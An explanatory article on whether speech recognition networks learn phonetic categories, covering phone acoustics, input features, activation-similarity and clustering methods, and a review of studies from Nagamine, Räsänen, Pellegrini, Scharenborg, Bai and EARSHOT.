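# Do speech recognition networks learn phonetic categories? The evidence from similar activations for similar sounds

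## Speech sounds, speech recognisers and the similarity test

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. The programs that do this, called speech recognisers, are now mostly artificial neural networks. These are large collections of simple numerical units joined by connections, whose strengths a training procedure adjusts until the output is close to the correct transcript. In the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put the share of wrong words in 2023 and 2024 at about 1.4% for clean audiobook speech and about 25% for dinner-party conversation recorded on distant microphones.

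Linguists sort speech sounds into categories such as vowels, stop consonants and nasals. A recogniser that learns from recordings and ordinary spelling is not given these categories, but it may learn something like them anyway. We can test this by comparing the numbers inside the network as it processes different sounds. If [p] and [t] produce similar numbers, and [p] and the vowel of "cat" produce very different ones, the network's internal state reflects something like the line between stops and vowels. It is easy to overrate this result, which is also easy to obtain, because stops and vowels already differ a great deal as sounds before any network processes them.

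### Phones, phonemes and sound classes

A phone is a speech sound described by how a speaker makes it or how it sounds, and phoneticians write it in square brackets: [p]. A phoneme is a unit that keeps words apart in a particular language, and it goes between slashes. Mesgarani, in *Reverse-engineering the cortical processing of speech*, gives the example of /b/ in "bad" and /d/ in "dad". Phones and phonemes do not match one to one. Most Americans pronounce the /t/ of "water" as a quick tap of the tongue, [dx], and a speaker may close off the /t/ of "suit" in the throat, [q]. English listeners take both for /t/. (These bracketed symbols belong to ARPAbet, an alphabet that spells American English phones with ordinary letters.)

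Phones fall into classes according to a few properties, called phonetic features. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), another chapter of the same textbook, describes the standard ones. Voicing is the vibration of the vocal folds. The consonants [b], [d], [g] and [z] and all the English vowels have it, while [p], [t], [k] and [s] lack it. Manner of articulation is how a speaker restricts the air. For a stop consonant, which many papers call a plosive, the speaker blocks the air completely, then releases it. For a fricative such as [f] or [s], the speaker leaves a gap narrow enough to hiss, and for a nasal such as [m] or [n], the air escapes through the nose. Place of articulation is where the restriction is greatest: the lips for [p], [b] and [m], the ridge behind the upper teeth for [t], [d] and [s], and the soft palate for [k] and [g].

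Consonants can therefore be more or less similar. [p] and [b] differ only in voicing, [p] and [t] only in place, and [p] and [z] in voicing, manner and place. Vowels obstruct the airflow much less, and phoneticians classify them by how high the tongue rises, how far forward its highest point is and whether the lips are round.

The clearest contrast is between vowels and stops. In a vowel, the vocal folds vibrate and produce a buzz. Folds that vibrate 115 times a second produce a wave at 115 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and weaker ones at 230, 345, 460 and so on. The mouth and throat then strengthen some of these frequencies and damp others, depending on the position of the tongue and lips. The strengthened bands are called formants, and phoneticians number them from the lowest up as F1, F2 and so on. Jurafsky and Martin's sample spectra show F1 at 268 Hz and F2 at 2,416 Hz for the vowel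 of "tea", 903 and 1,695 Hz for "cat", and 295 and 817 Hz for "moo". The vowels of "tea" and "moo" therefore have nearly the same F1 but very different F2s. The formants stay roughly level while the speaker holds the mouth still, but they glide in diphthongs such as the vowel of "soil".

A stop consists of silence, or near silence, while the lips or tongue block the air, followed by a short burst when they release it. Vowels are long, loud and regular. Both are easy to pick out in the word "baby" on a plot of the raw sound wave, so telling vowels from stops is about the easiest thing a speech network could do. Telling [p] from [t] is harder because both consist of a silence and a burst, and they differ in the fine detail of the burst and the sounds around it.

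Speakers also differ. In a telephone recording of a young woman saying "she just had a baby", the first vowel has an F1 of 540 Hz, twice that of "tea" above, although both vowels are the phone [iy]. A recogniser has to treat the two alike, which is one reason to expect a trained network to do more than reproduce the acoustic input.

### What the network receives

A microphone and its electronics turn changes in air pressure into a list of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second. For most recognisers, software then cuts this list into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and uses the Fourier transform to calculate how much energy each frame has at each frequency. A spectrogram plots these results with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and darker shades for more energy. A vowel appears as a stack of dark horizontal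 bars, called formants, and a stop consonant appears as a pale gap followed by a thin streak.

Two further steps imitate human hearing, which separates low frequencies better than high ones. The mel scale converts a frequency f in hertz to

mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700),

so that equal steps in mels sound like equal steps in pitch. The stretch from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz covers about 521 mels, the stretch from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 138. The software adds up the energy in bands of equal width in mels and takes the logarithm of each sum. The network then receives, for each frame, a list of perhaps 80 or 128 numbers.

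Many studies go one step further and use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, which are computed by treating the logarithm of the spectrum as a wave. The fast variations in this wave come from the vocal folds and carry the pitch, while the slow variations come from the shape of the mouth and throat. Keeping only the first 12 coefficients preserves the slow variations, which distinguish most phones, and removes the pitch. The usual MFCC vector adds a measure of energy to these 12, then the change in all 13 values over time and the change in that change, for 39 numbers in all.

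Engineers designed MFCCs to bring out the differences between phones, and the mel scale gives finer resolution at the low frequencies where formants distinguish vowels and nasals. The input therefore reflects a good deal of phonetic knowledge before the network processes it. Some newer models take the raw waveform instead, and their first layers learn to extract the frequency information.

### Layers, activations and training targets

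*Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (Krug et al., 2021) describes the basic unit of a network as computing a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a non-linear function to the result. One common function replaces every negative sum with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes spectrogram or MFCC frames as input, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. A layer of 512 units produces 512 activations at every time step. These form a vector, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so the distance between two such vectors can be calculated.

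The weights start out random. Training gradually changes them to reduce the error between the network's output and a target. The choice of target strongly affects what researchers can infer from a cluster of similar sounds.

Some networks are trained to label each frame with a phone, such as [p], [s] or [iy], so it is no surprise that they separate phones. How they group phones is a little more interesting, because the labels mark [p] and [b] as different without indicating that both are stops.

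Other networks are trained to output only letters, and English letters are a poor guide to sound. The letter c stands for [k] in "cougar" and [s] in "cell", while [k] can be written as c, k, ck or cc, or as part of x. These networks receive no phonetic descriptions, so if they group sounds by manner or place of articulation, the grouping needs another explanation, such as the demands of the task or the nature of the input.

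Self-supervised speech models train on recordings with no transcript. HuBERT, a widely used one, learns to predict masked stretches of the sound. Its first targets are 100 groups of similar MFCC vectors, so even without transcripts the training signal leans towards phonetic distinctions. Developers can later train such a model further on a smaller set of transcribed speech, so that it too outputs letters.

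Whatever the target, an experimenter who wants to know how the network responds to [p] must know where the [p]s are in the recording. The usual source is TIMIT, a set of American English recordings from the late 1980s. The catalogue entry from its distributor, the Linguistic Data Consortium (*TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus*), lists 630 speakers of eight major dialects, each reading ten sentences, for about five hours of speech. Phoneticians transcribed the phones of every sentence by hand, software aligned them with the sound, and people corrected the boundaries. The labels are narrow enough to include the tapped [dx] of "water", and they give the silent part of a stop its own symbol, so the closure before a [k] is "kcl". Krug and colleagues call these labels phonemes, as many engineering papers do, but they are phones.

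TIMIT is small by current standards and consists of people reading aloud. Studies that use other recordings usually get their labels from software, which looks up the pronunciation of the words and finds the best fit between that sequence and the sound. The accuracy of the boundaries is therefore limited by the software.

### The similarity test, step by step

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) carried out a now typical form of the test in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, using a network trained to match spoken captions to pictures. They ran recordings through the network and stored each layer's activations. Using the time labels, they averaged the activations over the duration of each occurrence of a sound, then averaged the results over all occurrences of that sound. This gave one vector per sound at each layer, called the sound's activation profile.

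Krug and colleagues took the reason for averaging from brain research, where a single recording of the brain's response to a stimulus contains a lot of unrelated activity that cancels out when many recordings are averaged. For a network, the unwanted variation comes from differences in speaker, neighbouring sounds and speed in the input. But averaging over the length of a stop blends its silence with its burst. An average also does not show how widely individual examples vary, so two phones can have clearly different profiles even when many of their examples overlap.

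Next come the distances between profiles. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line one. For profiles x and y with one entry per unit,

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …].

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors x and y, or 1 − (x·y)/(|x||y|), where x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries and |x| is the length of x. It doesn't depend on the overall strength of the activations. If one sound activates every unit twice as strongly as another, the cosine distance between them is zero but the Euclidean distance is not, so the choice of distance can matter when some sounds are louder.

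Hierarchical clustering then uses the distances to group the sounds. Each sound starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one is left. The joins form a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a set of clusters. The algorithm also needs a rule for measuring the distance between groups of several sounds. Krug and colleagues used the distance between the two groups' farthest members (complete linkage), while Alishahi and colleagues used Ward's rule, which joins the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. Krug and colleagues tried cutting the tree at four heights, found that their scores depended on the height, and advised against relying on a single setting.

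How clean the clusters are is a matter for the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced for data of any kind. Take one item. Let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A score near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a score near −1 means it would fit better in another cluster. An item alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The average score over all items describes the grouping as a whole.

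Rousseeuw gave two warnings that apply to speech sounds. Methods that divide data into a set number of groups always return that number, "whatever the data are like", and so does cutting a tree. A single outlier can also produce a high average score. Seven identical items and one remote outlier score 0.88, although the only structure there is that one item differs from the rest. Krug and colleagues add that well-separated clusters need not mean anything to a human reader. A score calculated on the clusters that the algorithm found measures how compact they are, not whether they are vowels and stops.

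The last step is therefore to compare the tree with the sound classes. Sometimes researchers only colour the tree by class and inspect it. Alishahi and colleagues also cut the tree into six clusters, to match the number of classes, and computed the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, corrected for chance agreement. Researchers can also skip the clustering and compute the silhouette score using the linguists' classes instead of clusters.

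### An invented example

Suppose a layer has only two units, and that the averages over many recordings come out as (8, 2) for /a/, (7, 3) for /e/, (1, 6) for /p/ and (2, 7) for /t/. These numbers are invented and come from no experiment. From /a/ to /e/ the difference is 1 on each unit, so the Euclidean distance is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. From /a/ to /p/ it is √(7² + 4²) = 8.06. The full set is:

| | /a/ | /e/ | /p/ | /t/ |
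|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/ | 0 | 1.41 | 8.06 | 7.81 |
| /e/ | 1.41 | 0 | 6.71 | 6.40 |
| /p/ | 8.06 | 6.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| /t/ | 7.81 | 6.40 | 1.41 | 0 |

Clustering joins /a/ with /e/ and /p/ with /t/, both at 1.41, and joins the two pairs at 8.06 under complete linkage. Cutting the tree between those heights gives one cluster of vowels and one of stops. In the silhouette score for /a/, a is its distance to /e/, 1.41, and b is the average of its distances to /p/ and /t/, 8.06 and 7.81, or 7.94. So s = (7.94 − 1.41)/7.94, about 0.82. The average over the four sounds is about 0.80. If the clusters had paired /a/ with /p/ and /e/ with /t/, the score for /a/ would have been about −0.43. Cosine distance also puts /a/ much closer to /e/ (0.01) than to /p/ (0.60).

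Even a network that has learned nothing could produce a result this good, because the four sounds may already lie this far apart in the spectrogram. Vowels are loud and regular, with steady formants, while stops are mostly silence. Two units that only copied the energy in one frequency band and the suddenness of the change in another could produce much the same table.

This worry arises in practice. Alishahi and colleagues ran the same steps on the MFCCs that went into their network. The distances between sounds in every layer correlated with the distances in the input, most strongly in the lower layers.

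### Present, learned, used

Papers on this subject tend to move between three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the sound classes are present, meaning that someone with the activations and the right labels can find them. A similarity test on a trained network can establish this, provided the match with the classes is better than chance and survives a change of distance measure or cutting height. A negative result does not rule the classes out, because Euclidean distance counts all units equally. If a layer marks voicing with 5 units out of 512, the other 507 can hide the difference.

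Saying that the network learned the classes means that training produced them. To show this, the same measurement must give a lower result on the input features and on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. A layer's activations cannot reveal anything about a given sound that was not already in the input, but training can change how the sounds are arranged, bringing the [iy]s of different speakers closer together and pushing [p] and [t] apart. The word "learned" should refer to an improvement of this kind over both baselines.

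The recogniser uses the classes only if they affect its output. Activations in a layer can differ clearly between vowels and stops even if later connections do not use the difference. A direct test would be to remove or alter the part of the activations that separates the two classes, leave the rest alone, and see whether the transcript then confuses vowels with stops but is otherwise little changed. Krug and colleagues provide partial evidence by weighting each activation by its sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in it would change the network's output. This keeps units with no influence on the output from shaping the clusters. It does not show that the recogniser relies on the grouping, because a unit can influence the output for reasons unrelated to whether the sound is a vowel or a stop.

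## Networks trained on phone labels

If a network trained to name phones has separate clusters for /p/ and /s/, the clusters mostly reflect the labels it was trained on. This circularity objection applies whenever an experimenter looks for the categories the labels supplied.

The form of the labels limits the objection. In the usual scheme, the label for a phone is a list of zeros with a single 1 in that phone's position. With 39 phones there are 39 such lists, and the distance between any two of them is √2. By that measure /p/ is exactly as far from /b/ as from the vowel of "cat". If the network still produces similar activations for /p/ and /b/, or for all six English stops, the labels did not supply that grouping, which is coarser than they are. Nor did they supply anything finer, such as a difference between the /t/ of "stop" and the /t/ of "top", because both carry the same label. (Most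 phone labels of this sort are broad, roughly one per phoneme of the language, so slashes suit them better than square brackets.)

Only structure finer or coarser than the phone labels therefore counts as evidence of learned categories. Even that structure could reflect acoustic similarity in the input, since /p/ and /b/ already sound alike.

### Units tuned to manner and place

Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, examined a phone recogniser one unit at a time. Mesgarani's lecture slides describe the set-up. The input was 11 consecutive frames of mel-scaled energies and their rates of change, from clean recordings in the Wall Street Journal corpus of read speech. The network had five hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 units each, and 41 output units for the phone labels.

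The group took its main measure, the phoneme selectivity index, from its earlier work on brain recordings. For a given unit and phoneme, the index counts how many other phonemes evoke a clearly weaker response. With 39 phonemes, the maximum is 38, which means that the unit responds clearly more strongly to this phoneme than to any other. Nagamine and colleagues called a unit selective for a phoneme if the index was at least 25. Each unit has one score per phoneme, and clustering the units by these scores shows what kinds of unit the layer contains.

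Many units responded to groups of sounds that share phonetic features. One unit shown in the slides responded to all six stops and to the consonants that begin "chin" and "gin", which also start with a complete closure. Another responded only to the voiceless sounds in that set. A third responded most strongly to /p/, /b/, /m/, /f/ and /v/, which all involve the lips. Nagamine and colleagues found units selective for particular manners and places of articulation as early as the first hidden layer, and the selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers.

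These groupings are coarser than the labels, so the circularity objection doesn't apply to them. It is less clear how much they result from training. All closures look alike on a spectrogram, and a first-layer unit, which works directly on the spectrogram, could respond to all of them for that reason alone. The lip unit is harder to explain this way, because /m/ is a steady hum and /f/ is a hiss. But lip consonants shift the formants of neighbouring vowels in similar ways, and an 11-frame window is long enough to include part of a neighbouring vowel.

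The study also found differences among sounds that shared the label /t/. The group recorded how strongly many instances of /t/ activated the units selective for /t/, then clustered the instances. In the first hidden layer, the /t/s in one cluster generally followed a hissing sound such as /s/, while those in another did not. Unit 83 responded both to the hiss and to the /t/ after it. Units 135 and 65 responded only to the /t/, but unit 135 was otherwise selective for high-frequency stops and unit 65 for sounds like "sh" and "ch". Nagamine and colleagues concluded that each unit becomes tuned to a particular acoustic version of a feature, and that together such units let the network give very different sounds the same label. An activation profile would not have shown these differences because it averages over all the /t/s.

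In the follow-up *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017) worked out the linear transformation that the whole network applies to each sample. These transformations formed prototypes that covered the variation within each class. In the workshop talk *Feature Representation and Transformation in Multilayer Perceptron Acoustic Models*, Nagamine (2017) described them as templates for the variants of a class. On this account, the network handles several kinds of /t/ separately and gives them all the same label, rather than using a single pattern for /t/.

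The other follow-up examined sounds that are hard to tell apart. In *On the Role of Nonlinear Transformations in Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2016) used linear regression to predict each layer's activations and treated the remaining error as the nonlinear part of the layer's computation. That part grew with depth. A classifier trained on each layer also separated the phones better in the deeper layers. For /p/, /t/ and /k/, the early layers separated the easy instances, while the deeper layers stretched the space mainly around the difficult ones.

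The stretching is good evidence of an effect of training, since it occurs where the labels separate sounds that barely differ acoustically. It also complicates the similarity test, because training on phone labels pushes /p/, /t/ and /k/ apart. A network could therefore get better at recognising phones while its activations for these stops become less similar.

### The same speech without labels

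This evidence does not show how much of the phone structure depends on the labels. Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016), in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by training networks with and without phone labels. They were interested in infants, who learn the sounds of a language without labels.

The supervised network had five hidden layers of 256 units, as before. The researchers gave each phone a random list of 40 numbers and trained the network to output the average of the lists for the phones in its 11-frame window. Because the lists were random, they contained no information about which phones resemble each other, as /p/ and /b/ do.

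Two kinds of unsupervised network received the same input. An autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer, here 32 units wide, and learns to reconstruct the input from that layer's activations. A deep belief network learns one layer at a time, fitting a statistical model to the activations of the layer below. The reasoning was that naming a phone takes far fewer numbers than describing its sound in full, so a network that has to compress speech might learn to represent phones if phone identity accounts for most of the variation in the sound.

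To compare the layers, the researchers used the F-ratio, the variance between phones divided by the variance within phones. Take a single unit, and let K be the number of phones, N the total number of samples, n_k the number of samples of phone k, m_k the unit's average activation for that phone and m its average over all samples. In the standard form,

F = [Σ n_k (m_k − m)² / (K − 1)] / [Σ Σ (x − m_k)² / (N − K)],

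where the double sum runs over every sample x of every phone.

Suppose a unit's activations are 1, 2 and 3 for three samples of /p/, and 7, 8 and 9 for three samples of /s/. The averages are 2 and 8, and the overall average is 5. The top of the fraction is (3 × 9 + 3 × 9)/1 = 54 and the bottom is 4/4 = 1, so F is 54. If the samples of each phone were three times as spread out around the same averages, the bottom would be 9 and F would fall to 6. A high F-ratio means a unit responds similarly to different samples of the same phone and differently to different phones. The researchers averaged the F-ratio over the units of a layer.

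They also tested each layer as a whole with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a vector by a vote among the most similar labelled vectors. The test used 19,706 samples from TIMIT, excluding silences and closures. In each sample, at least ten of the 11 frames had to belong to one phone. Ten frames span about a tenth of a second, longer than most stop bursts, so the set must have over-represented vowels and fricatives. But results with a five-frame window were similar.

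In the supervised network, deeper layers were more selective for phones and less sensitive to the speaker's gender. The largest improvement in phone selectivity was 11%. Unsupervised networks with a narrow middle layer did no better than the input, and the best of the wider versions improved on it by only 2.7%. The table gives the percentage of samples that the classifier labelled correctly from each hidden layer of some of these networks.

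| Network and units per layer | Property | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 256 in every layer | phone | 64.0 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| Autoencoder, 256 in every layer | gender | 84.7 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Autoencoder, 128-64-8-64-128 | phone | 60.6 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Autoencoder, 128-64-8-64-128 | gender | 79.0 | 75.5 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
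| Deep belief network, 256 in every layer | phone | 62.0 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Deep belief network, 128-64-8-64-128 | phone | 59.4 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.2 |

The wide autoencoder kept information about the phone and the speaker's gender about equally well from first layer to last. Narrowing the middle layer to eight units lost some of both, so compression alone did not make the networks discard the speaker and keep the phone. The result was the same for recordings of one speaker with a vocabulary of about 80 words, so variation between speakers was not the only obstacle.

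This experiment comes closer than the 2015 one to showing that the supervised network learned its phone structure. Phones are easier to read from its deeper layers than from the input, which was not true of networks that received the same input without labels. Because the labels made the difference, the experiment also supports the circularity objection for phones. It does not show that labels are necessary. Räsänen and colleagues suggested that networks with a longer memory for context might do better, and later models trained on unlabelled speech do learn phoneme and syllable contexts, according to *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*.

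### Single units and whole layers

In the unsupervised networks with a narrow middle, the F-ratio rose in the later layers, but the nearest-neighbour classifier did worse there. The F-ratio is calculated for each unit separately and then averaged. If many units mark the same contrast, each can have a high ratio even though the layer as a whole distinguishes few phones.

The supervised network showed a related effect in the opposite direction. Räsänen and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each unit's activation and the phone label, which measures in bits how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the phone. Identifying one of 39 equally likely phones takes 5.3 bits. In deeper layers, the whole pattern of activations was a better guide to the phone, but the values for single units clustered near the low end and highly informative units were rarer.

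An invented example with four equally likely phones, /p/, /b/, /s/ and /z/, shows how this can happen. Identifying one of them takes 2 bits. In one layer, three units all switch on for the stops and off for the fricatives. Each unit carries 1 bit, but because they are identical, the whole layer also carries only 1 bit and can't distinguish /p/ from /b/. In another layer, the first unit switches on for everything except /p/, the second for everything except /b/, and the third for everything except /s/. Each unit carries only 0.81 bits, but together they identify all four phones because each phone produces a different on-off pattern.

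Räsänen and colleagues attributed their result to distributed coding in the deeper layers, where one unit helps to encode several phones and each phone depends on many units. They warned that a unit's preference for some group of sounds should not be mistaken for knowledge of a category, because any unit examined by itself will prefer some coherent subset of its inputs.

This may not conflict with the 2015 finding that units became more explicitly selective with depth, because the two measures capture different things. Suppose all 39 English phonemes, 15 vowels and 24 consonants, are equally common. A unit that switched on for all 15 vowels and nothing else would carry 0.96 bits. A unit that switched on for the six stops and nothing else would be a much more specific phonetic detector, but it would carry only 0.62 bits, because most of the time it would indicate only that the sound was not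 a stop. Units can therefore become more narrowly selective while each carries less information. Finding out whether this happened in these networks would require comparing the two measures unit by unit.

The distinction also matters for a result that seems to contradict the one on unlabelled speech. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* describes a model that learns to represent sounds with few active units at a time, a method that needs no phone labels. Its lower layers showed no distinctive phoneme selectivity, but all 173 active units in its sixth stage strongly preferred some subset of phonemes. However, the evidence is selectivity indices for single units, and a layer could contain selective units even if it was no better than the input at telling phones apart.

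More recent work tries to separate the mixed signals instead of looking for single units that are already unmixed. Parra, in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express one layer of HuBERT as a larger set of units. A small subset of the new units consistently aligned with phonetic events.

### Clusters in a French phone recogniser

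If the code is distributed across units, clustering whole layers is a better test than inspecting single units. Pellegrini and Mouysset (2016) did this in *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques*, with a network trained to recognise 33 French phones. The recordings were 100 hours of people reading from the newspaper *Le Monde*. The network began with two convolution layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position on the spectrogram to map where patterns occur. Each was followed by a step that kept only the strongest value among neighbouring frequencies. Three dense layers of 1,024 units followed, with each unit connected to every unit in the previous layer.

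The researchers ran 100 samples of each phone through the network, 3,300 in all, and stored the activations of every layer except the output. They clustered individual samples, whereas many other studies cluster averages, so variation within each phone made a good result harder to get.

First they grouped the samples into 33 clusters and checked how well these matched the 33 phones. They named each cluster after its most common phone. For a cluster named /t/, the precision P is the share of its samples that are /t/, and the recall R is the share of all /t/ samples that are in that cluster. The F-measure (unrelated to the F-ratio) combines them as 2PR/(P + R). It rose from 34% in the first convolution layer to 74% in the last dense layer.

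These figures come from applying t-SNE, which maps the samples so that close neighbours stay close, and then spectral clustering, which can find clusters of irregular shape. These steps helped a good deal in the early layers, but in the dense layers a simple clustering method on the unprocessed activations did about as well. The deeper layers had therefore separated the phones in a way that simple methods could detect.

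Pellegrini and Mouysset also clustered the raw input spectrograms, with F-measures between 30% and 40%. The first convolution layer was therefore hardly better than the input, and nearly all the improvement came in later layers. This supports the claim that the network learned to separate the phones, which its phone labels trained it to do.

The second experiment is more interesting because the number of clusters was not fixed in advance. The researchers chose the number that made the members of each cluster most similar to one another and the clusters most different. With spectral clustering, that number was seven, and the clusters corresponded to recognisable classes of French sounds.

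| Sounds grouped in one cluster | Share of their samples in it |
|---|---|
| /a/ and the vowels of "sept" and "neuf" (mid to open vowels) | 93% |
| /m/, /n/ and the "gn" of "agneau" (nasal consonants) | 92% |
| /i/, /y/, /e/ and the glide of "huit" (close vowels) | 82.7% |
| /s/, /f/ and the fricatives of "chat" and "joue" | 81.3% |
| /o/, /u/, the vowel of "sort" and the glide /w/ (rounded sounds) | 76% |
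| /p/, /t/, /k/, /b/, /d/, /g/ (stops) | 68% |
| the vowels of "banc", "bon" and "vin" (nasal vowels) | 60% |

The labels did not indicate these classes. The percentages measure how much of each class reached its cluster, but not what other sounds the cluster contained. The French /R/ and /l/ had no cluster of their own and were scattered over several. The two glides joined the vowels they sound most like, /w/ with /u/ and the glide of "huit" with /y/, as they would if sounds were grouped by acoustic similarity.

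The number of clusters, seven, also depends on the clustering method. The simpler method, k-means, gave 17 clusters by its own version of the criterion. It divided the stops into three clusters, which contained 71.3% of the /b/, /d/ and /g/ samples, 87% of the /t/ samples, and 92% of the /p/ and /k/ samples. These clusters all make phonetic sense, but they group the sounds differently from the original seven.

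A more serious problem is that Pellegrini and Mouysset used only samples that the network had classified correctly. Its phone error rate was 26.7%, so the analysis left out many difficult cases. The output layer computes its answer directly from the last dense layer, so any sample it labels correctly must already be on the right side of the boundaries there. This need not be true in the earlier layers. The selection therefore probably exaggerates the rise from 34% to 74%. It may also make the sound classes look more separate than they are, since the excluded errors are where one would expect /b/ to be close to /v/, or a nasal vowel to its plain counterpart.

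The broad classes may also not have needed much training. When the researchers averaged the first convolution layer's activations over the 100 samples of each phone, /p/, /t/ and /k/ were already close together and near /b/, /d/ and /g/. The fricatives formed two groups, voiced and voiceless, and almost all the vowels were together. Yet this layer was hardly better than the raw input at separating individual phones. Abderrazek, Fredouille and colleagues (2022) report in *Validation of the Neuro-Concept Detector framework for the characterization of speech disorders* that some units in the classification layers of later French phone recognisers also detect phonetic features.

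### Labels coarser than the phone

Experimenters can also avoid the circularity objection by training the network on fewer categories than they look for. Scharenborg, van der Gouw and colleagues (2019), in *The Representation of Speech in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on two labels, vowel and consonant. These labels did not distinguish /s/ from /t/, or one vowel from another.

The material was about 135,000 words of Dutch read aloud, with phonetic transcriptions made by hand. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and labelled 85.5% of the frames correctly. It recognised 92% of fricative frames and 91% of stop frames as consonants, but only 64% of the frames of approximants such as /l/, /r/ and /j/ (the first sound of "yes"). For /j/ alone the figure was 54%, little better than chance. These mistakes make phonetic sense, because approximants hardly obstruct the airflow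 and some phoneticians call them half-vowels.

The researchers picked 1,024 frames at random, drew t-SNE maps of their activations and coloured the points by category. Vowels and consonants overlapped heavily in the input and became more separate with each layer, as the labels required. In the maps of the third hidden layer, frames of the same phone also tended to lie together. One group, far from the rest, contained mainly /p/, /t/, /k/, /s/ and /z/, and stops and fricatives were clearly separate within the region they shared. Nasals and approximants were less distinct. Long and short vowels tended to form separate groups, as did front, central and back vowels.

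Place of articulation was the exception, as the consonants formed few clear clusters when coloured by place. Yet Dutch listeners need place to tell /p/ from /t/, just as they need manner to tell /t/ from /s/.

Scharenborg and colleagues concluded from the maps that the network appears to learn structures people use to understand speech, without being explicitly trained to do so. The maps are weaker evidence than this suggests. They show the structure in the third layer, but manner and place were not mapped for any other layer. The map of the input is coloured only by vowel and consonant, so a reader cannot tell whether stops and fricatives were already separate before the first hidden layer. The researchers also judged the maps by eye, without a score. Bai, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring how phone classification neural networks learn phonetic information*, point out that the sizes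 of t-SNE clusters and the distances between them do not directly reflect the original space, so even the isolation of the /p, t, k, s, z/ group may be partly due to the method.

The pattern of successes and failures fits a simpler account. Training with two labels does not push a network to separate stops from fricatives, nor does it push strongly towards merging them. Large acoustic differences, such as silence against hiss, will tend to survive three layers of processing, while smaller ones, such as the detail of a burst that distinguishes /p/ from /t/, may get lost. Tongue position in vowels survives because it sets the formants, which are prominent. The researchers suggested that the network relied on spectral information more than on anything else.

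By contrast, the 2015 recogniser, whose labels required it to separate /p/ from /t/, had units selective for place of articulation. The two studies differ in language, network and method, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that networks learn to distinguish place when the labels depend on it, while differences of manner are large enough to show up either way.

### Where the unlabelled structure comes from

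Structure in the activations that is absent from the labels may still come from the input. A classifier tends to respond similarly to inputs that are hard to tell apart, so its activations can preserve similarities between inputs even when the labels don't encode them.

*Deep learning as a tool for neural data analysis* (2018) describes networks trained to identify spoken syllables, not from sound but from recordings of the brain area that controls movements of the mouth. The labels did not indicate which syllables used the same part of the mouth. When the researchers averaged the network's outputs and clustered them, the syllables still grouped by articulator, such as the lips or the tongue, and then by place of articulation within each. The researchers treated this grouping as structure already present in the brain recordings that the network made easier to see, and that seems right.

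The clearest speech example comes from Bai and colleagues, who trained a phone recogniser on TIMIT with a hidden layer of only two units. The network had to choose among 49 labels using only the two values from this layer, so each frame could be plotted directly in two dimensions, without t-SNE. Vowels, nasals, strong fricatives and silence each had their own region. Voiced stops lay above voiceless ones. From left to right, the voiced stops were /d/, /g/, /b/ and the voiceless stops were /t/, /k/, /p/, so both groups had the same order by place of articulation, though it did not run from front to back. Voiced fricatives also lay above voiceless ones. The layout of the vowels strongly resembled phoneticians' chart of F1 against F2.

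The labels contain none of that order. But F1 and F2 are properties of the sound, and a network that has to fit 49 phones into a small space will make fewer bad mistakes if it puts similar sounds side by side. In the wider layers, Bai and colleagues found a triangle with vowels, strong fricatives and silence at the corners. They suggested that the layers might represent phonetic properties (voicing, friction and silence) or acoustic ones (the amount of energy at low and high frequencies), and the triangle fits both interpretations.

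Training a network without phone labels is a stricter test of circularity. In *EARSHOT*, Magnuson, You and colleagues (2020) trained a model with one hidden layer of 512 units to recognise 1,000 English words spoken by ten synthetic voices. The target for each word was a random pattern of 300 numbers, with 10 set to 1, that stood for the word's meaning. Words that sound alike, such as "cat" and "can", had unrelated targets, so the targets contained no phone labels and no information about which sounds are similar.

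The researchers then calculated the phoneme selectivity index by averaging each unit's response over the first 100 milliseconds of a phoneme and counting the other phonemes to which the unit's response was more than 0.3 lower. About half the units had structured responses, with preferences for phonetically similar phonemes and for shared features, much like the responses Mesgarani's group had recorded from the human brain.

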